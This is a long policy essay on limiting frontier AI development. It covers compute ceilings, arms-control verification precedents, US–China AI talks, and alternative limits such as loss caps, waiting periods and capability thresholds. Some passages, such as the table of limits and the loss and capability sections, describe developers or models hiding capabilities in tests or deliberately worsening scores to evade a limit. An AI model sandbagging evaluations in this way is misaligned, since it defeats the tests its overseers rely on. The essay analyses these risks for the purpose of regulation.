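Algorithmic progress would do the most to weaken a compute ceiling. Barnett cites estimates of that progress ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At the high end, a training run of 1e24 FLOP a year from now would match a run of 6e25 FLOP with today's methods, about three times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Because the range is so wide, a government cannot know whether a ceiling will stay effective for years or for months.

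Once a developer has trained a dangerous model, limits on training are no longer enough. Training might take 100,000 chips, but a few could run the finished model, so inspectors would have to monitor far smaller sites. Deleting the model would not reassure a rival state, because nobody can prove that no copy exists. The weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, so a copy would fit on a portable drive.

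Barnett works at MIRI and co-wrote its draft treaty, and his list describes the damage delay would do to a system like the one in that treaty. A government that would accept a looser ceiling, or just reports from companies, would lose less by waiting. Waiting could also help inspectors, since the on-chip monitoring they lack might be ready in a few years. But that monitoring would work only in new or refitted chips, so every year of delay adds chips without it. The least demanding precaution is to start registering chips now, which commits nobody to a ceiling.

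### Warships by the ton

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships to 35,000 tons each and capped each navy's total tonnage of battleships and of aircraft carriers. A ship's weight varies with what it carries, so the five naval powers agreed on a new measure, "standard displacement". This was the weight of a ship with its crew, ammunition and stores on board, but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. Navies that had to cross the Pacific could therefore carry more fuel without building smaller ships.

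The exclusions soon caused trouble. The treaty let navies add up to 3,000 tons to existing ships for protection against aircraft and submarines. The United States used this clause for two new aircraft carriers, the Lexington and the Saratoga, which each displaced about 36,000 tons. It still listed them officially at 33,000 tons, the limit for such ships.

Each navy reported the displacement of its own ships, and the treaty provided no inspectors or court. In 1936 the Italian cruiser Gorizia, which displaced more than 11,000 tons, had to put into Gibraltar for repairs, where the British could see that it was far over the 10,000-ton limit. Britain does not seem to have pressed the matter. Japan had already announced in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, which expired at the end of 1936 with such disputes unresolved.

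The treaty still eliminated far more tonnage than cheating added to these ships. It worked less well for cruisers, because it limited their size but not their number. The naval powers began building cruisers right at the 10,000-ton limit, so in 1930 three of them agreed to limit total cruiser tonnage as well. A ceiling on single training runs would likewise limit the size of each run but not the number of runs.

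To measure training compute, Scher and colleagues count each operation as it is or convert it to the 16-bit equivalent, whichever gives the higher total, so a developer gains nothing by changing the number format. But they define a training run as a process that adjusts a model's weights, so the compute an existing model uses to write training data does not clearly count, although it would under the European guidelines. Each side in an AI treaty could leave that compute out of its total and use as much of it as it likes.

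### Nuclear tests by the kiloton

In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground nuclear tests of more than 150 kilotons. A kiloton is a trillion calories of energy, about what 1,000 tons of TNT release. The two countries agreed on the unit, but neither could directly measure the other's explosions from abroad, so each had to estimate their size from the earthquake waves they caused.

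The negotiators knew that a bomb can be stronger than its designers expect. They agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for an explanation. An AI treaty would need less tolerance of this kind, because a developer can stop a training run when it reaches the limit.

In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations of the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. Many seismologists disagreed. The rock under the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carries earthquake waves better than the rock in Nevada, where the Americans had worked out how strong a wave each kiloton produces, so explosions in Kazakhstan looked bigger than they were. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, found that the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit once scientists allowed for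 the geology and the uncertainty of the method.

The two governments settled the argument by measuring tests together. In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and in September American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. Both teams used cables near the bomb as well as seismometers. In 1990 the governments added a protocol that allowed such on-site measurements for tests planned above 50 kilotons. The treaty entered into force that December, 16 years after its signature and some weeks after the last Soviet test.

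American and Chinese inspectors could prepare for similar disputes by measuring training runs of a known size in each other's data centres. They would learn how power use and network traffic relate to FLOP on different chips before either side had a reason to accuse the other. The American and Soviet governments said they would respect the test ban's limit from 1976, but took another 12 years to agree on a joint measurement. AI training methods would change a great deal in that time, so the US and China would have to agree sooner.

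### Where the US–China talks stand

China and the United States held their first government talks on AI risks in Switzerland in 2024. The American delegation wanted to discuss runaway AI, but the Chinese soon turned to US export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Beijing tends to see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. The two countries nevertheless agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

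The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments. They set up a regular dialogue at a summit in September and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the next meeting would take place by November. The official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are almost identical. Both governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits, but Washington calls the subject "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI.

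Even the incident channel needs further agreement. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to decide which incidents to share. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

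Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared methods could help a future treaty, because inspectors would need to agree on what they had found.

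Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in major military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called more generally for joint efforts to keep AI under human control.

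The US and Chinese governments scheduled another round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs are likely to take up much of their time.

A common ceiling would conflict with what the American and Chinese governments now want. Bessent says American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad, and China objected. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would give up the American lead. China would have to accept inspectors from the United States, which is trying to keep the best chips away from it. In return, the limit would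 stop the United States from using its advantage in chips to train larger models.

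## Would a ceiling slow AI development, and would another limit do better?

A fixed ceiling on training compute would slow AI development without stopping it. Developers would keep improving their methods, let finished models work longer on each answer, and train new models on the output of older ones. In late November 2026, leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic proposed limiting other things, such as how well a model predicts text and how soon a new model may help build its successor.

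### Better methods under a fixed ceiling

If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, then after three years a training run at a ceiling of 1e26 FLOP can achieve what takes 2.7e27 FLOP today (3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times as much). With a sixfold cut each year, it can achieve what takes 2.16e28 FLOP today, which is 216 times the ceiling.

The ceiling would still slow progress, because the training compute of frontier models has also grown about fivefold a year. Combined with a threefold yearly improvement in methods, this is like increasing compute fifteenfold each year. A fixed ceiling would end the growth in compute and leave only the improvement in methods, so developers would take about two and a half years to make the progress they now make in one.

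| Yearly improvement in methods | What a run of 1e26 FLOP is worth after three years | Time needed under the ceiling for one year of normal progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (doubling every nine months) | 1.6e27 FLOP | 2.7 years |
| Threefold | 2.7e27 FLOP | 2.5 years |
| Sixfold | 2.2e28 FLOP | 1.9 years |
| Sixtyfold | 2.2e31 FLOP | 1.4 years |

The last column assumes that the ceiling does not slow the search for better methods, which may be too pessimistic.

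A ceiling below the present frontier also sets developers back at the start. The Sanders–Casar limit of 1e25 FLOP is a fiftieth of Grok 4's estimated training compute. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, making up the difference would take about three and a half years from Grok 4's release in mid-2025. If they became six times as efficient each year, it would take a little over two years. Under MIRI's ceiling of 1e24 FLOP, it would take nearly six years at the slower rate and three and a half at the faster one.

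Nobody knows which row of the table is right. The threefold figure comes from 2024 work by Anson Ho and colleagues, while Barnett's *The Closing Window* gives a range of threefold to sixtyfold. The estimates differ partly in what they count as a method. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, which leaves out most of what developers gain from post-training. Epoch AI credits the reasoning techniques of late 2024 with a roughly tenfold saving in pre-training compute. Multiplying that by the ordinary threefold gain gives thirtyfold for a single year.

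Estimates based on older models may be too low, because methods may now be improving faster. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. If methods improved at twice their old pace, a threefold yearly gain would become ninefold. Other estimates may be too high to apply under a strict ceiling, because some methods save more compute in large runs than in the small ones it would allow.

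This uncertainty makes it hard to write a schedule of falling ceilings into law. If Congress lowered the ceiling threefold every year but methods improved sixfold every year, the ceiling would be eight times too high after three years.

### Longer answers and borrowed ones

A ceiling on training would not limit inference, the compute used to run a trained model. A reasoning model usually gives better answers if it writes out more intermediate steps, which takes more compute per answer. On a rough reading of published results, tripling this compute improves performance about as much as a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. A developer at its training ceiling could therefore get a similar improvement by letting its model work three times as long on each problem. This would be expensive for a service with hundreds of millions of users, but much less so for a company that runs the model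 on its own research.

A developer can also train on the output of someone else's model. ChinaTalk cites a campaign by the Chinese company Alibaba that involved 151 million exchanges and targeted software engineering and long tasks. American companies now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests its safeguards have cut the harvested data by 90% to 99%. But coding models remain exposed because they often edit files and run tests on the customer's own computer, where the customer can record every action.

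Training a model to imitate a stronger one mostly brings it up towards the stronger model's level, so imitation would help developers who are behind more than those at the frontier. Developers at the frontier could instead let an existing model work for hours on hard problems, check the answers, and train the next model on the correct ones. Whether a ceiling covered the compute used to generate those answers would depend on its counting rules.

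### How much compute does a new method take?

A ceiling could also slow progress in methods, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) tried to measure how much they need. He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in two well-documented open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or in their direct predecessors. For each innovation, he added up the compute used to train models for the original paper and recorded the combined speed of the chips.

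Some of the most important ideas took very little compute to develop. The experiments behind the transformer, the design that nearly all language models use, took about 4e19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. A single H100 could do the same amount of computation in 11 hours at full speed. Nine of the 36 innovations took negligible compute, mostly because they were more efficient ways to do the same mathematics, which researchers could check without training whole models. Even so, testing them could require a lot of hardware. Researchers tested one of the nine, ZeRO, which spreads training across many chips, on hardware as fast as about 50 H100s.

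Barnett then found that limiting the experiments in each paper to the compute used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would a limit of eight H100s. Both limits are below the levels at which monitoring would begin under MIRI's draft treaty. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow progress in methods dramatically.

The compute used to develop new methods grew about 2.5-fold a year among those that took a significant amount. If that continues, the median will reach 1e24 FLOP in 2028, on hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. A limit at those levels might slow research noticeably. But Barnett's totals include all the experiments in a paper, whereas MIRI's ceiling applies to each run, so a team could legally use 1e24 FLOP across a hundred runs of 1e22 each.

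The study has biases that could make it understate or overstate how much a ceiling would slow research. Published papers leave out most failed experiments and often the later tests on larger models, and closed companies such as OpenAI publish few of their methods. Research may therefore need much more compute than the study suggests, in which case a ceiling would slow it more. But researchers with less compute would run smaller experiments and abandon weak ideas sooner, and they might also look for methods that suit small runs.

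The count also gives every innovation equal weight, although the transformer mattered far more than most. A limit that allowed half of the innovations could therefore allow much more or much less than half of the progress. The count also leaves out post-training, which has produced many recent gains. Still, the study shows fairly convincingly that a ceiling on single runs would leave most experiments untouched. A yearly allowance or a ceiling on research compute would restrict them more.

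### How much time would a 15% ceiling buy?

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that their 15% ceiling on capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year. They use the term for a period in which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves ever faster. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that time to set up something more durable, such as MIRI's international agreement.

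A simple calculation gives a similar figure. Before the ceiling, the company in their example uses 66% of its compute for capabilities. Cutting this share to 15% divides its capabilities compute by 4.4. If its total compute quadruples every year, as OpenAI's recently has, its capabilities compute stays about 13 months behind where it would have been without the ceiling. If progress in methods depends entirely on that compute, capability also falls 13 months behind. If methods improve threefold a year regardless, the delay is about seven months.

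| Share of compute used for capabilities | Delay if methods improve as before | Delay if methods depend entirely on research compute |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4 months | 7 months |
| 21% | 6 months | 10 months |
| 15% | 7 months | 13 months |
| 5% | 12 months | 22 months |

A full year's delay is therefore near the top of the range for a 15% ceiling, and it requires accurate audits. If an audit error let companies use 21% instead, the delay would be only six to ten months.

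The calculation leaves out two effects that could be large. Companies under the ceiling would serve more customers and could spend the extra revenue on chips, so their total compute might grow faster than before. But compute becomes more important as AI systems do more of the research, because those systems run on it. A company that wanted to run a million copies of an automated researcher would have to fit them into its 15%, so the ceiling could slow research most at the stage that worries the people who proposed it.

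### What happens when the limit ends?

Critics of slowdowns warn of an "overhang" of compute, methods or capability that builds up unused under a limit and could cause a jump when the limit ends. Suppose a ceiling holds training runs at 1e26 FLOP while developers keep buying chips. After three years of the usual fivefold annual growth, they could train with 125 times as much compute as soon as the ceiling ended. Under a 15% share ceiling, the company in Larsen and Dean's example could raise its research compute only 4.4-fold, but within days, by taking chips from customers.

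Larsen, Lifland and Westover acknowledge in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026) that almost every way of slowing AI creates an overhang. If a company moves compute to customers, it can move that compute back. A waiting period leaves a capable model that researchers are not yet using. A limit on models' prediction error leaves better training methods unused, and a rival could steal them. They would therefore also restrict the development of new pre-training methods.

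They argue that an overhang counts against a limit only if the harm from faster progress later outweighs the benefit of the extra time. That depends on how people use the time. If safety researchers learn most from the newest models, a year without new models followed by a sudden leap could leave them badly prepared. The year is worth more if they mainly need time to build better monitoring and security. A share ceiling has an advantage here because new models would still appear, but more slowly.

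A legislature can also reduce the jump by lifting the limit gradually. If it raised a ceiling on training runs fivefold every year, the largest runs would grow at their old rate from a lower starting point. The Sanders–Casar pause would end all at once, when the new federal department was ready, although the department could then spread out its approvals.

### Would China overtake the United States?

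A ceiling that applied only to American companies might let Chinese ones catch up. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese models are six to seven months behind by public release date. The real gap may be about two months longer, because American companies often use their best models internally before releasing them.

ChinaTalk argues that much of China's progress depends on following American companies closely. Chinese companies train on the output of American models, copy methods that others have proven, and buy datasets for a fraction of what the first customers paid. Drawing on work by the think tank IFP, ChinaTalk estimates that they would otherwise be 13 to 14 months behind. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that training on American models' output halves that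 lead.

On the same scale, a 15% ceiling would shrink the American advantage in research compute from 16-fold to 3.6-fold if Chinese companies kept dividing their compute as they do now. A 3.6-fold advantage would give a lead of about six months, or three if Chinese companies again won back half. This supports ChinaTalk's conclusion that limits on compute would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. But a 5% ceiling would leave a lead of about one month.

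A fixed ceiling on training runs would be worse for the United States, because Chinese developers could eventually match the largest American runs. If Chinese runs started at a sixteenth of the ceiling and grew fivefold a year, they would reach it in about 21 months, and American law would not stop them from going further. Export controls on chips could delay this.

There is a good case that ChinaTalk is too optimistic. Scher and colleagues think a Chinese company would catch up within about six months if the United States stopped alone. Chinese companies could still copy existing American models and published methods, and spies could still steal unpublished methods. If American companies have really cut off most of the data that Chinese companies harvest, China is already less dependent on new American models, and an American slowdown would hold it back less. ChinaTalk also notes that the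 two countries are closest in coding, the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

Barnett's results support the same conclusion. If new methods take so little compute, Chinese companies probably have enough chips to develop their own, and he expects export controls to do little to slow them. ChinaTalk replies, citing Anson Ho, that we have no good reason to expect companies with less compute to find better methods faster, since those with more can run more experiments. This is a persuasive reason to think China would not normally pull ahead, but it is less reassuring under an American ceiling, which would reduce the number of experiments American companies could run.

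Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states could build AI first. Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, and a pause would hurt his company. But he does want to slow down, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that he puts the American lead at rarely more than six to twelve months. A lead of that size could allow a moderate American ceiling for perhaps a year, but a strict or permanent one would need China's agreement.

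### Other things a law could limit

A limit is easier to enforce if a developer can tell in advance whether it will comply, if cheating is difficult, and if a judge can decide whether someone broke the rule.

| What the law limits | Can a developer tell beforehand? | Likely way around it | What a court would have to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for a training run | Yes, approximately | Better methods, more inference, other models' output | Which operations count |
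| Prediction error on text | Roughly, from smaller runs | Making the model look worse at prediction | Whether the test showed the model's real ability |
| Use of a new model in research | The length of the wait, but not always whether it applies | Many small upgrades | Whether an upgrade was significant, and what the research was for |
| Capabilities in tests | No | Hiding capabilities during testing | Whether the tests were good enough |
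| Assessed risk | No | Choosing sympathetic assessors | Whether the assessment was reasonable |
| Number of chips or data centres | Yes | Faster chips, or renting abroad | Who controls the hardware |

### Prediction error

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed on 22 November that developers agree on limits tied to how well their models predict text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), he argues that most modern AI techniques use intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of data. Improving a model's predictions should therefore lead to new capabilities, whatever method the developer uses.

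Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave probability p to the token that actually came next, its error is −ln(p), which is zero for a perfect prediction. The average error over a text is called the loss, or log-perplexity. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports OpenAI's scores on its internal code, which OpenAI had kept out of training.

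| Model | Loss | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to solve open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

A limit could be just above 0.70, for example, until researchers could better monitor what models are doing. Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

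A limit on how low a model's pre-training loss may go would restrict gains from better pre-training methods as well as from more compute, which is its great advantage over a compute ceiling. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who considers loss much better than compute alone for this reason. A developer can also forecast the loss of a large run from smaller ones, check it throughout training, and stop at the limit.

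A limit on loss has a serious gap, because step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its loss, as Pachocki himself acknowledges in a passage quoted in Mint's *Explained*. The loss score doesn't measure what a developer adds in post-training. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that post-training alone could turn an existing pre-trained model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then most likely build smarter systems despite the limit.

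Companies' scores are also hard to compare because the companies use different test texts and training data, and may divide text into tokens differently. If one company's tokens average four characters and another's five, a loss of 0.80 per token for the first is equivalent to 1.00 for the second. A regulator could solve this by measuring loss per character on a shared text. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could create such a test fairly easily. It would need to be secret and cover a broader range of text than OpenAI's own code, which competitors cannot use.

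Unlike on an ordinary AI test, a developer near the limit would cheat to get a worse score. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that gave the letter Z a probability of zero could still be very capable, but its loss on normal English would be infinite. Auditors would spot that trick at once but might miss a subtler one, such as training data that weakens the model on the test text but not in its work. Some changes that worsen the score could be innocent, for example if a company stopped training its models to predict one token at a time. Auditors would have to study the code and data, and perhaps train the model briefly to recover abilities its developer had hidden.

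Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by publishing the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but says that a complete system of limits would have to make up for its drawbacks. Larsen and colleagues would welcome a limit on loss, though they prefer other proposals. A court could enforce a loss limit if a statute specified the test, the text and the procedure. OpenAI has not proposed such a statute. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) points out that the later statement by OpenAI's leaders leaves out the government's role and the consequences for companies that break the rules.

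### A waiting period for new models

On 30 November Amodei proposed a legal waiting period before developers may use a significantly more capable model to improve the next generation. It would last about 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could extend it. Anthropic is trying a shorter version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security work. UA.News reports that Amodei compares the wait to the control rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

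The delay depends on how much better the new model is than the previous one. Suppose a company would need 120 days of research with its newest model to build the next one, and the previous model is 80% as useful for this work. If the company used the previous model during the wait, a 14-day wait would delay the next model by about three days, and a 90-day wait would delay it by 18. If the previous model were only 20% as useful, the same waits would delay it by 11 and 72 days. The rule would therefore slow development most when each model was much better than the last, which is when self-improvement could get out of control.

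It would do little to slow research by people or by the older model, and it would not limit the size of the next training run. Lifland and colleagues suggested a much longer wait, perhaps nine months, in their August proposals.

A court could easily tell whether a company had waited long enough, but it would be harder to judge whether a model was "significantly more capable". A company could replace one big upgrade with ten small ones and claim that none was significant. A better rule would compare each new version with the last model that had completed its wait. The law would also have to cover unfinished models, or a company could use one for research during its final weeks of training, before the wait began. The exception for safety work would again raise the problem of separating that work from capabilities research, though the job logs that Larsen and Dean want companies to keep would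 help auditors to check.

### Capability and risk

Amodei also discussed limiting the compute that companies devote to making models more capable. According to UA.News, he would rather have an agency set capability thresholds and forbid companies to train or deploy models beyond them without matching safeguards. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that officials could block internal training and use, under a clear procedure, if a model posed unacceptable risks.

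A limit on dangerous capabilities would target what worries people, and a company that made its models safe could train them as large as it liked. That would clearly appeal to Anthropic, which has plenty of compute. But as with the Sanders–Casar ban on superintelligence, a developer could not be sure before training that its model would comply. Testers may also miss a capability, either because they ask the wrong questions or because the model performs worse in tests than it could. A judge would then have to decide whether the testing was adequate, probably with expert witnesses on both sides.

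Some critics think such thresholds are too weak. Representative Casar responded that the country must ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* calls even the best practices that Anthropic hopes its rivals will copy "woefully inadequate". Anthropic has, however, postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, although smaller research projects continue and will make up some of the lost time.

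A limit on assessed risk is the most direct option and the hardest to enforce. Lifland and colleagues illustrate such a limit with a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, which adds up to about 11% over a year. Nuclear regulators also use estimates of rare accidents, but they can draw on decades of data about pump and valve failures. There is no such record for AI catastrophes, so two competent assessors could easily differ by a factor of ten. A court could check whether the assessors were independent and had considered the evidence, but it could hardly decide whether the true figure was 0.5% or 2%.

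### Chips and data centres

Violations of hardware limits are the easiest to prove in court, because inspectors can count chips and buildings, and a company knows what it plans to buy. These limits restrict experiments and inference as well as training. They weaken as manufacturers make faster chips, unless the law limits total computing speed instead of the number of chips. A limit on data centres, like the one in the moratorium bill, is even looser for companies that already have a lot of hardware.

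Chinese companies have about a sixteenth of the compute of their American competitors but are only six or seven months behind, which is some evidence of how limited hardware affects development. A hardware limit that applied to everyone would probably slow development more, because no one would be ahead to learn from. But IFP's estimate suggests that even then, a sixteenfold cut in compute would delay development by only about 13 months.

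### Adjusting a compute ceiling by its results

A legislature could use prediction error to correct the main weakness of a compute ceiling, which is that better training methods let developers build more capable models with the same compute. The law would still limit FLOP, so a developer would know before training whether a run was legal. Each year, a regulator would measure how much compute the best methods needed to reach a fixed prediction error on a standard text. If that amount fell from 1e26 to 3.3e25 FLOP, the regulator would cut the ceiling to a third of its previous level.

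This would replace a guess about progress in pre-training methods with a measurement. It would miss gains from post-training, so the regulator would need a second test for those. Companies would also have a reason to hide their best methods, since revealing them would lower the ceiling for everyone. Auditors would have to take the methods from the companies' code and try them in small training runs. If Congress wrote the formula into the statute, the ceiling could fall without a new act, and the agency would make few discretionary decisions that companies could challenge.
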